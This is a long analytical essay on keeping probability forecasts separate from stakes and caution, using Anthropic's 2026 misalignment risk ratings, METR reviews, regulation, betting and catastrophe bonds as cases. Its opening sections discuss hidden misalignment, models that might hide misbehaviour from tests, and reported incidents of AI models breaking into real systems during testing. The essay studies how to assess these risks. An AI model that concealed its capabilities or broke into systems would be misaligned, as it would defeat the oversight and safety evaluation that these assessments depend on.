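In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy. According to *Section 2* of an online guide to one of its system cards, under this version Anthropic gives less weight to whether a model has crossed a threshold and more to an overall judgment of risk, which it explains in regular risk reports. Anthropic expresses this judgment in words.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from misalignment, or behaviour the developer does not intend, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) gave the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its body, and Anthropic then corrected the summary. In August the rating rose to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity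 incidents in which AI models broke into real systems during tests. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to its "increased uncertainty" after these incidents.

Uncertainty about a risk can raise its estimated probability even when the most likely figure stays the same. Suppose a company was sure that the risk was 0.1%, and now thinks there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood its models and the risk is 5%. Its overall estimate should rise to about 0.6% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%), although 0.1% is still most likely. Anthropic gave no number, so readers can't tell whether it reasoned this way or chose a more cautious word for the same estimate.

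The word also has to cover both likelihood and severity. An Anthropic risk document from April had a separate heading for each, but the severity it described was a "very large increase" in the likelihood of major harms from later, more powerful AI systems, so it measured the severity of one harm by how much it raised the probability of others. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) combines the two, arguing that the "expected harm" is low both from known misalignment and from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations. A 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a one-in-a-million chance of $900 billion have the same expected loss of $900,000, but a company would need very different safeguards against them.

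For hidden misalignment that is severe and affects everything a model does, Anthropic does give a separate likelihood, "very unlikely". It supports this with four arguments, two of which lead to "unlikely" and two only to "somewhat unlikely". If those phrases mean 20% and 35%, and the arguments are independent, together they would lower the probability from even odds to about 2%. But some of the arguments rely on Anthropic having noticed nothing severe in earlier models or in its tests, which is poor evidence if a model can hide its misbehaviour. If the four arguments are either all sound or all unsound, they would not lower the probability much below 20%. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on its claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

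In November, Anthropic again gave a rating of "low", this time to Mythos 5.2, which is worse than the "very low" it gave Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic said the rating had changed in August because the company was less certain, so the two ratings are a poor guide to which model behaves better.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the "low" but says such judgments are ultimately "a function of vibes". He writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides. In its biology tests, for example, experts using Mythos 5.2 produced reports that graders estimated would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that this didn't cross the next biology threshold, but asks what score would have. A company that doesn't decide this before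 the test can unintentionally raise the threshold each time a model approaches it.

### When is an early warning due?

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to double the pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed the company's reasoning several times. In May 2026, it found that the company's February report did not adequately support the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was "very low" (METR, 2026). METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk could still have been very low.

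In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a warning can be justified even when a catastrophe is unlikely.

Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If Anthropic acts only when its best estimate reaches 2, an estimate of 1.9 is too low. If it acts whenever it can't rule out that a threshold has been crossed, as it did with the weapons threshold for Opus 4, it should have acted already. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed for Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) considered it unlikely, though uncertain, that the model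 could fully automate AI research, but an early warning requires much less than full automation.

The opposite complaint to the one about unlimited caution is that a developer who waits for proof may act too late. If each model is only slightly better than the last, no single improvement may be large enough to prove the danger. OpenAI gave that reason for treating ChatGPT agent as High, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's biology tests would catch the decisive step in advance.

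Outside reviewers can help, depending on their terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report itself, and Anthropic could veto its publication. The reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A veto is still a problem because readers never see the reviews a company blocks, although METR's published criticisms are some reassurance.

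A risk rating also can't determine whether to release a model. Anthropic's February report included a section on the benefits of its work as a leading AI company. The company should weigh those benefits when deciding on a release, since a delay would forgo some of them, but they should not affect the word it chooses to describe the risk. Good reasons to withhold a model should likewise affect the decision but not the rating. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, attributes the company's decision not to release its internal "Model 2" to increased concern about risk. If that is correct, outsiders can infer something about Anthropic's caution from the decision, but not how probable it thinks harm is.

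### How governments define the danger

The same OECD database classes an event as a hazard if an AI system could "plausibly" lead to harm. This very low threshold is reasonable for a database, where a false alarm only adds an unnecessary entry, but it would be a poor test for banning a product.

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, without specifying how to combine them. Its stricter rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which is a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's wide reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is the definition's only reference to how likely the harm must be.

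The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can then argue that it poses no systemic risk. As with ASL-3, the safeguards apply when there is doubt. Officials can measure the amount of computation early and developers can't easily dispute it, although it measures neither the probability of a disaster nor its severity. In the terms of signal detection theory, it is a crude test with a low criterion. It will get cruder as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

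A developer above the threshold must test its model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties are much less burdensome than a ban, so a much lower probability of harm can justify them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes the duties in more detail. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and to leave a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin is a good place for caution because a worried company can widen it without changing its estimate. But the code lets companies give their estimates in words, and a word like "low" may already include a margin that readers can't see.

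The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprepared. The report doesn't say which error is worse, and the answer varies by measure. Requiring developers to report incidents is cheap and produces evidence, so there is little reason to wait. Halting all development is expensive, and whether to wait depends on the probability and size of the harm and on how much anyone would learn in the meantime.

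### Could a regulator set a number?

In other industries, regulators often do. Aircraft designers have to show that a failure likely to destroy the plane is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. For hazardous sites such as chemical plants, Dutch guidelines limit the annual chance of an accident that kills N or more people to

10⁻³/N².

The limit is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in a billion for a thousand, so a hundred times as many deaths makes it ten thousand times stricter. If the guideline treated all deaths equally, the limit would be only a hundred times stricter. The authors made it steeper because they considered one large accident worse than many small ones with the same total of deaths. The formula is therefore a loss function as well as a limit on probability. It should not be extended to human extinction, where it would give an annual limit of about 1 in 10²³.

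AI companies have so far put numbers mainly on the size of possible harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for what is sufficient. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they did not have to express those thresholds as probabilities.

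A legal limit on the probability of catastrophe would force someone to say openly how much risk is acceptable, but it would be hard to show that a model complies. By the rule of three, even 3 million releases without a catastrophe would only just support a limit of one in a million per release. Aircraft makers can test components and calculate how their failures combine, but AI developers have no comparable method for a model's behaviour. A company that wanted to release its model could also lower its estimate to meet the limit, and nobody could prove it wrong.

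In 2024 the governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in which companies would use a limit on risk to help choose their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding what to do, because tests can measure capabilities more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 0.01% annual chance of an attack from each model, and a capable model without safeguards would create a 1% chance. A developer could then leave the safeguards off only if it put the chance that its model had the capability below 1%. Outsiders could argue that the regulator's limit was too lax, that the 1% estimate for an attack was too low, or that the developer's tests were too weak to show that the capability was so unlikely.

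## Can probabilities be kept free of stakes at all?

Arguing about a regulator's limit separately from a developer's estimate makes sense only if people can form and report an estimate without letting the stakes affect it. There are serious reasons to doubt that they can. A person's choices alone don't reveal their credence, some philosophers of science think researchers make value judgments whenever they estimate a probability, and some epistemologists think the stakes affect what a person knows.

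### What does a bet reveal?

One way to measure someone's credence is to find the most she would pay for a bet. If she would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, her credence in rain seems to be 20%, assuming a dollar is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one.

Let p be her credence, q the highest price she will pay for a small ticket, v₁ the value to her of an extra dollar if the event happens, and v₀ its value if it doesn't. At that price, her expected gain equals her expected loss:

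p × v₁ × (1 − q) = (1 − p) × v₀ × q,

which gives

q/(1 − q) = (v₁/v₀) × p/(1 − p).

This is the same formula as for the forecaster whose employer punished underestimates more heavily, with v₁/v₀ in place of the weight w. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of money, or of anything else, depends on which event happens. The table shows what someone with a credence of 20% would pay.

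| Value of a dollar if the event happens, compared with if it doesn't | Highest price for a $1 ticket |
|---|---|
| Three times as much | 43 cents |
| The same | 20 cents |
| A tenth as much | 2.4 cents |
| Nothing | 0 cents |

A farmer without crop insurance might be in the first row for a drought, and a survivor of a disaster that closed most of the shops might be in the third. Human extinction belongs in the last row. A ticket that pays after extinction is worthless both to someone who is 99% sure extinction is coming and to someone who thinks it impossible, so we can't use the ticket's price to infer what either of them believes.

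The standard analysis is a 1988 paper by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. It covers tickets like these, scoring rules, and lotteries, in which the expert chooses between a prize if the event happens and a known chance of the same prize. Kadane and Winkler's no-stakes condition holds when the expert has nothing else at stake in the event. If she meets that condition but is averse to risk, the lottery reveals her credence exactly, and the other two methods get closer to it as the payments shrink towards zero. If she is averse to risk and has other stakes, all three methods can give the wrong credence.

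Smaller payments don't solve that problem, because the ratio v₁/v₀ stays the same however small the ticket is. A proper scoring rule paid in dollars has the same flaw, since the earlier proof that the Brier score rewards honesty depends on a given penalty being equally bad whatever happens. A London meteorologist probably meets the no-stakes condition when forecasting rain in Peru, but nobody meets it when forecasting human extinction.

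The same difficulty arises outside betting. In the example of the delayed AI release, the official acted on a 2% chance of a $20 billion loss. She would have made the same decision given a 20% chance of a $2 billion loss, since the expected loss is $400 million in both cases. In general, if we multiply the probability of an event by some number, divide the value of everything that depends on it by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%, all of the person's choices stay the same. Even years of observing her choices wouldn't tell us which description is right, unless we had some other way to find out what she values.

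### Bets on the end of the world

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 up front in a bet like the one between the sceptic and the worried researcher. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan (2017) called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030.

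Yudkowsky may have accepted these terms without thinking that the chance of doom by 2030 was above his break-even point. That point is 35% if his money could otherwise earn 2% a year above inflation, which makes the $200 worth about $155 in 2017 money. In a comment under the announcement, he explained that he had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars, while Caplan had never lost one, and that he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to help humanity. He added that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about what would happen.

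In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second wager, of $250 now against $500 in 2030. The same arithmetic puts the break-even chance at about 46%. He also remarks that he has never met an AI doomer who was borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, as he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. The lack of borrowing is weak evidence about what they believe, because someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% still expects a 90% chance of having to repay the debt, and people who mostly care about their children's future may not enjoy a spending spree much.

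Turning down Caplan's bet isn't strong evidence either. The economist Scott Sumner commented on the 2017 post that, apart from the publicity, the bet was just a loan. The second bet amounts to borrowing at roughly 19% a year above inflation, so even someone certain of doom should refuse it if they can get a lower rate from a bank.

How much a dollar is worth to the bettors also matters when they bet on good outcomes. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a wager agreed in August 2026 on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. If a dollar is worth the same to the bettors whether or not the boom happens, the break-even credence is 20%. If the boom would make them so rich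 that a dollar was worth half as much to them, the break-even credence is 33%. If AI took their jobs and left them living on their savings, a dollar might be worth twice as much, and the break-even credence would be 11%.

### The price of disaster insurance

Insurers can issue catastrophe bonds, which put a market price on disaster risk. Buyers receive interest plus an extra payment called the spread, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. *An Application of Geometric Riemannian Pricing Algorithm for Valuing Catastrophe Bonds* (Safarveisi, 2026) uses market data from a $250 million bond that covered California earthquakes from 2014. Investors' expected loss was 0.25% a year, but the spread was 2.20%, almost nine times as much.

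Safarveisi calculates that over the bond's life, the market priced it as if the triggering disaster were about 9.2 times as likely as in the earthquake model. The modeled chance of triggering the bond was 0.49% a year, so the market's figure was roughly 4.5%. Economists call the market's figure a risk-neutral probability, meaning the probability that would make the price fair to an investor who cared only about the average return. Real investors also want compensation for the risk of a large loss.

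The compensation changes with the market. According to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), the average spread on new bonds was 4.82 times the expected loss in the second quarter of 2023, 3.14 times in the same quarter of 2025 and 2.29 times in 2026. The multiple fell because investors had become keener to buy and accepted less for bearing the same expected loss. Someone who took these prices for forecasts might wrongly conclude that hurricanes and earthquakes had become half as likely in three years. Some of the safest bonds still paid more than ten times their expected loss, so prices can be most misleading about the likelihood of the rarest disasters.

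Part of the gap could come from investors believing that the earthquake models are too optimistic. Prices can't show whether they do, or even whether they are charging for more frequent earthquakes or for more destructive ones. Safarveisi proves that the two are almost impossible to tell apart in the bond's price, and has to use a mathematical rule to divide the premium between them.

Prediction markets have a milder version of the problem. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) explains that the price of a yes-or-no contract doesn't normally match the probability of the event, partly because traders dislike risk and partly because a bet at long odds offers one side a much larger return on its money than the other.

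### Caution that looks like pessimism

An engineer designing an autopilot may not fully trust her model of the aircraft. In robust control, she considers a range of models and picks the settings that do best under the worst of them. She needn't think the worst model is likely, but she often ends up with the same design as someone who believed that model was true.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the simplest rule of this kind, minimax, which chooses the option with the least bad worst case. Suppose a factory can spend $10 million on a flood barrier or risk a $100 million flood. Minimax favours the barrier, because the worst case is then a loss of $10 million. Under the cost-loss rule, the barrier is worthwhile at any credence above 10%. The factory's owners therefore act as if they think a flood is at least 10% likely, though their credence may be 1%, or they may have none. *Valuation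 and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) describes Wald's general result that, under weak conditions, a minimax decision is also the best decision for someone who starts with the probabilities least favourable to them.

A less extreme version allows the engineer to consider bad models but penalizes them for straying from her best estimate. For a yes-or-no event, her worst-case probability q then satisfies

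q/(1 − q) = exp(L/θ) × p/(1 − p),

where L is the extra loss she would suffer from the event under her chosen design, and θ is larger the more she trusts her model. If p is 1% and L/θ is 2.3, her odds rise tenfold and q is about 9%. In well-behaved problems, her cautious design is exactly the one she would choose if she believed the 9% and simply minimized her expected loss.

An observer can't tell caution from pessimism in a single decision, but can over several. A cautious water authority may plan its reservoirs as if next year had a 60% chance of being very dry, and its flood walls as if it had a 60% chance of being very wet. Nobody could coherently believe both, since the two chances add up to 120%. Similarly, if the loss in the engineer's problem doubled, her worst-case probability would jump from 9% to 50% without any new evidence about the aircraft, but a credence shouldn't change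 just because the stakes do.

### Do scientists have to make value judgments?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that weighing the stakes is part of science itself. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question. Philosophers now call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

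The philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of contamination is 0.1%, and the doctor will accept at most 0.01% and the vet at most 1%. If the scientist declares the batch safe, she endangers the children, and if she declares it unsafe, the monkeys go without a vaccine they should have. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is wrong for everyone who can accept more risk. If she reports the 0.1% chance instead, the doctor can reject the batch and the vet can use it.

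Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 0.1% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.1%, so the scientist still has to decide when she has enough evidence. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He is right about credences, since a person can be 30% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about her own confidence. But he also listed difficulties with his view and said they might be fatal. For instance, nobody had a satisfactory theory of how much a given body of evidence supports a hypothesis, and textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching probabilities.

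Rudner's reply is stronger when it concerns what scientists publish. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), the philosopher Katie Steele revived his conclusion by examining how advisers have to report their views and how private decisions differ from public ones. An adviser with a vague credence of around 10% may have to choose between a box for "under 10%" and one for "10% to 30%". The evidence doesn't settle which is right, and if one error would be worse than the other, she has a reason to favor the box that risks the lesser error. A form that asked for a number would remove much of this problem, though she would still have to turn a vague opinion into a definite figure.

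### Choices made on the way to a probability

In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. One of her cases was the study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which pathologists had to decide whether growths in rats' livers were cancerous. Groups of experts disagreed about the same slides. For example, if 10 of 50 rats have clear tumours and another 5 are borderline, the pathologist gets a cancer rate of 20% by leaving out the borderline cases or 30% by including them to be safe. Whoever later calculates the risk to humans may never learn that she made a choice.

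Philosophers had long tried to protect the objectivity of science by separating how researchers come up with ideas from how they test them. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, points out that values could not be completely excluded even from testing. One example is reading slides, which is part of testing.

Jeffrey's remedy would work here in principle. The pathologist could give each borderline growth a 50% chance of being cancerous, which would make the expected rate 25%. In practice, a large study involves thousands of small judgments about slides, instruments and missing records, and nobody has time to assign a probability to each one.

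Choosing a model raises a harder problem. Rats in experiments get much larger doses than most people do. In one model, the risk falls in proportion to the dose, while in another, doses below a certain level do no harm. If the data fit both, a scientist may choose the first to protect the public. A regulator who then applies a strict limit to her result counts the harm to the public twice, as the road crew's over-cautious forecaster did. The scientist should instead report both results and her credence in each model. But she can include only the models that somebody has built, and people build models of the dangers they care about. A probability can therefore depend on old decisions about what was worth studying, even if everyone who works on it today is neutral. The same is true of risk estimates from an AI company that has tested its systems thoroughly for help with biological weapons and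 hardly at all for anything else.

In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal by recommending more modest claims. If scientists can't establish a precise probability without making contested value judgments, they can weaken the claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, either by reporting a range or by saying only what the evidence doesn't rule out. This still requires a standard for reasonable doubt, but the standard is so demanding that people with very different values can accept it.

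Betz's advice works well when the range is narrow enough to use. A finding that a chemical causes between 10 and 40 cancers a year may be enough for a regulator whose limit is 5. A finding that AI has between a 0.1% and a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe is easy to defend but helps very little with decisions. Belief and Plausibility had the same problem. When officials ask the scientist which value in the range she would bet on, she is giving a credence again.

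### Can higher stakes make you know less?

Some philosophers hold that whether someone knows a thing depends partly on how much they stand to lose by being wrong about it. On this view, I can know that my stove is off when I go down to check the mail but not when I am leaving for a week, even if my memory of turning it off is equally good in both cases. The view is called pragmatic encroachment, because practical matters encroach on what looked like a purely factual question.

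Most versions of the view that knowledge depends on stakes leave credence alone. Suppose I am 99.9% sure that my stove is off, and I would pay $2 to avoid going back upstairs to check. If I am only getting the mail, the worst outcome is a bad smell and a headache, which I might count as a $20 loss. The expected loss is 2 cents, so I can treat the stove as off. If I am going away for a week, the flat could explode, which would be a $300,000 loss. The expected loss is then $300, so I should go back. I can no longer take it for granted that the stove is off, which on this view means I no longer know it. But the 0.1% chance that it is on has to be the same in both calculations, because the $300 comes from multiplying that chance by a larger loss.

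The statement "we don't know that this AI model is safe" is therefore as ambiguous as a warning of "high" risk. It could mean that the evidence of safety is poor, or that the evidence is good but not good enough for such high stakes.

Experiments on whether ordinary people talk about knowledge this way have given conflicting results (reviewed in Francis, Beaman and Hansen, 2019, *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism*). Several studies found an effect of stakes and others found none. A large cross-cultural study found one among Spanish, Japanese and British participants, but not among the other 16 nationalities it sampled.

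Francis and colleagues then varied the stakes over four levels instead of the usual two. In one story, a researcher called Elaine follows every step on a checklist for making a vaccine. In the mildest version, a mistake would give one volunteer the symptoms of a cold. In the worst, it would kill 100 volunteers after days of excruciating pain. Participants were about as willing to say that Elaine knew she was making the vaccine correctly in the worst version as in the mildest. The study found no effect in five other stories either.

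The results changed when the researchers asked how many times someone would have to check before she knew. In several stories, people demanded more checks when more was at stake. Critics say this method measures something other than knowledge, because participants may be answering the practical question of how often she *ought* to check. That is a decision threshold and should depend on the stakes. Francis and colleagues think they can partly answer this objection, because in some of the experiments higher stakes also led more people to say that she could never know, however often she checked, which is hard to read as advice about checking. Either way, the questions were about knowledge, so the answers don't show that anyone's credence changed.

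A few philosophers go further and let the stakes affect rational credence itself, but a person whose credence shifts in this way can be led into a guaranteed loss. Suppose a man's credence in a flood is 2% when little is at stake and 10% when a lot is. He would pay up to $100,000 for a ticket that pays $1 million after a flood. Suppose he buys one at that price, and someone then asks him for a million separate tickets that each pay $1 after the same flood. If he treats each sale as a small matter, he will sell them for 2 cents apiece, or $20,000 in all. He loses $80,000 whether or not there is a flood, because if there is one, the $1 million he collects goes to the holders of the tickets he sold.

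### How much of the separation survives?

The measurement objection shows that credences can't be inferred from behaviour or prices without first knowing what the outcomes are worth to the people involved. Douglas's cases show that value judgments affect every probability estimate at some stage of the research.

The other difficulties in science make it harder to separate probabilities from stakes, but it is still worth trying. Coarse categories, untested models and thousands of small judgments all allow caution to influence an estimate, though researchers can record many of their choices and show how much the result depends on them. The severity effect may also distort people's estimates, which is a reason to check them for the influence of stakes but doesn't suggest that this influence improves them.

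None of this justifies raising a credence because the stakes are high. Most versions of pragmatic encroachment aren't meant to justify that, and Rudner's argument depends on keeping credence separate from stakes. He could say that the drug calls for more confidence than the belt buckles only because confidence means the same thing in both cases. Safarveisi likewise needed the earthquake model's probability to show that the market's figure was nine times as high. No comparable model exists for human extinction by AI, and no bet on it can pay the winner afterwards, so the main way to find out someone's credence is to ask them.

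## How can a forecast be requested and reported so that caution stays out of it?

If a company asks an adviser "How worried should we be about this model?", she must choose an event and a date, estimate the event's probability, judge how bad it would be and decide how much risk is tolerable. A company that hears only "very worried" can't tell which of those judgments produced the answer, so it should ask for each one separately.

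### What to ask, and whom

| Question | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is each level of harm by a given date if nobody takes further precautions? | Forecasters |
| What would the precaution cost, and what share of the harm would it prevent? | The people who would carry it out, checked by outsiders |
| How bad is each outcome compared with the others? | People who answer to those at risk |
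| Above what probability will we act? | Whoever is accountable for the decision, before seeing the forecast |

The threshold is C/(rL), so the answer to the last question follows from the answers to the previous two. If the decision-maker works it out before the forecast arrives, she can't adjust the threshold to suit a decision she has already made.

Asking for each answer separately isn't enough to keep caution out of the forecast. The weather professionals in Southeast Asia had a separate scale for severity, and many still rated severe impacts as more likely. Having different people give the answers should help more, but the evidence is indirect. Harris's participants gave higher estimates when the farmer still had a decision to make, so a forecaster may be less inclined to exaggerate if someone else gives the advice.

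The weather form also allowed only one tick. Liefgreen and colleagues point out that a storm can have a high chance of minor damage and a low chance of severe damage, so a forecaster with one tick has to choose which to report. An AI developer could avoid this by asking for separate probabilities that, by the end of 2030, its model will cause more than 1,000 deaths, more than a million deaths, and the death of a tenth of humanity.

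Earlier forecasts can influence later ones too. In Indonesia and Vietnam, forecasters gave a higher likelihood one day before an event if the forecast two days earlier had been for a severe impact, even though the latest information was the same. They may reasonably have thought the older forecast was still informative. Asking a second forecaster who hasn't seen the first estimate would help show whether the evidence justifies the higher figure.

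When forecasting a date or an amount, the company should follow Gneiting's advice and ask for a probability distribution, or at least for specific percentiles, such as the years by which the chance of arrival reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

### Separating assessment from management

US regulators faced a similar problem with toxic chemicals. After bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin and asbestos, Congress asked for a study of whether to separate the scientific analysis of risks from decisions about what to do about them. The National Research Council's resulting report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), distinguished risk assessment, which uses the available facts to describe a danger to health, from risk management, which weighs the options and chooses one.

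The committee recommended a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two but advised against moving risk assessment to a separate organization. It found no clear advantage in any one structure, and it expected assessors outside the agencies to be slower to produce the reports that regulators needed. AI forecasts should likewise be kept distinct from decisions without separating forecasters from decision-makers, because forecasters can't define a useful event without talking to the person who has to make the decision.

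The committee also knew that scientists make policy choices during an assessment, such as how to extrapolate from rats to humans when several methods are plausible. It wanted assessors to explain each choice in writing, outside scientists to review the important assessments, and agencies to agree on standard assumptions in advance. An assessor can't choose an assumption to suit a particular case if the agency has already set it, and a critic who knows the assumption can redo the calculation with a different one.

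Standard assumptions can still have caution built into them. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) aimed for a "plausible upper bound" on cancer risk and rarely told its own policy makers the range of estimates or the most likely one. They objected more to regulation targeting the wrong risks than to its strictness. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will then look 2.5 times as dangerous as A. If the regulator bans B and everyone switches to A, the risk doubles.

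An AI company could make this mistake if one team assessed the risk of biological weapons and a more cautious team assessed the risk of losing control of a model. Caution also tends to raise estimates most for the risks people understand least, because those have the widest range of plausible values.

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted assessors to assign a probability to each estimate of a risk and report the weighted average. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the average is 1.9 in 100,000. A cautious assessor would report 1 in 10,000, about five times the average, and one who reported only the most likely value would give 1 in 100,000, about half the average. They saw reporting a range of estimates as an important first step because it would show policy makers how uncertain the risk is. But policy makers given only a range would have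 to judge the science themselves. They also argued that if people dread cancer more than other causes of death, regulators should give cancer deaths more weight in the decision without changing the risk estimate.

### How small margins multiply

An assessor often multiplies several uncertain factors, such as how much of a chemical escapes, how much of that people breathe in and how harmful each dose is. If she doubles each of five independent factors to be safe, her answer is 32 times the expected risk.

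It is also much less likely to be exceeded than she may realize. Suppose there are three independent factors, each with a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm is normally distributed. Let the logarithms all have the same standard deviation, s. The 95th percentile of each logarithm is 1.645s above its mean, so using all three puts the logarithm of the product 3 × 1.645s above its mean. But the standard deviation of the sum of the three logarithms is only √3 × s, because high values of one factor often coincide with low values of another. In standard deviations, the estimate is therefore

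(3 × 1.645s)/(√3 × s) = 2.85

above the mean, which is about the 99.8th percentile. The assessor may think she has allowed a 5% chance that the risk is higher than her estimate, but the chance is really about 0.2%. To put the product at its own 95th percentile, she should set each factor at about its 83rd.

Arguments about AI risk often multiply several probabilities. Someone might put the chance that a company builds a dangerous system at 40%, the chance that its safeguards then fail at 20%, and the chance that the failure leads to catastrophe at 10%. The product is 0.8%. Doubling each figure to be safe raises it to 6.4%, although no single change looks outrageous.

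### The regulators' defence

The National Research Council returned to the subject in 1994, but its committee couldn't agree on how cautious the EPA's standard assumptions should be, so it printed two opposing appendices. In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Adam Finkel argues for assumptions that are scientifically plausible and protect health. The reply, *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, argues instead for the best available science and central estimates.

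Finkel's mathematical argument is his best. When a quantity is very uncertain, a few extremely high possibilities pull its average far above its median. If the standard error of a log-normal quantity is a factor of 25 in either direction, the average is almost as high as the 95th percentile. Multiplying the 95th percentiles of three such quantities gives only about 1.4 times the expected risk, even though the result is at the 99.8th percentile. If each 95th percentile were instead five times the median, their product would be about 30 times the expected risk.

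A median can seriously understate a risk, and a high percentile doesn't always exaggerate it. This is a reason to report the average, which accounts for the width of the distribution, rather than a high percentile. Always using the 95th percentile would overstate one risk 30-fold and another hardly at all, which is the inconsistency that Nichols and Zeckhauser criticized.

Finkel also argues that the public would rather waste some money than lose lives, and compares regulators to a traveller who leaves early for the airport because missing a plane is worse than waiting for one. The traveller is right to leave early, but she doesn't need anyone to exaggerate how long the taxi takes. If she, her travel agent and the taxi company each add 20 minutes without telling the others, she will wait an extra hour.

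He also points out that the Clean Air Act requires an "ample margin of safety". In the 1987 case he cites, the court said the head of the EPA could respond to uncertainty by setting a limit below the level previously found to be safe. The limit is a good place for the margin because the estimate stays the same and everyone can see how much stricter the limit is.

An older rule for food additives and pesticides also puts the safety margin in the limit. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) traces it to two government scientists in the early 1950s, who took the highest dose that had shown no effect in animals and divided it by 100. They allowed a factor of ten because people might be more sensitive than animals, and another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. These factors are partly estimates and partly caution, but the scientists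 didn't present the result as a probability of harm. Anyone who disagrees with the factor of 100 can use another number.

Finkel also argues that unknown hazards are more likely to raise a risk than lower it, though he accepts that surprises can do either. If he is right, this is evidence about the risk, and forecasters should include it in their credences.

### When nobody can collect the prize

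These procedures assume that forecasters try to be accurate, and a proper scoring rule normally gives them a reason to. It fails for extinction. Suppose a forecaster with credence p reports q and will pay a penalty equal to the squared error, but only if humanity survives. Her expected penalty is

(1 − p)q²,

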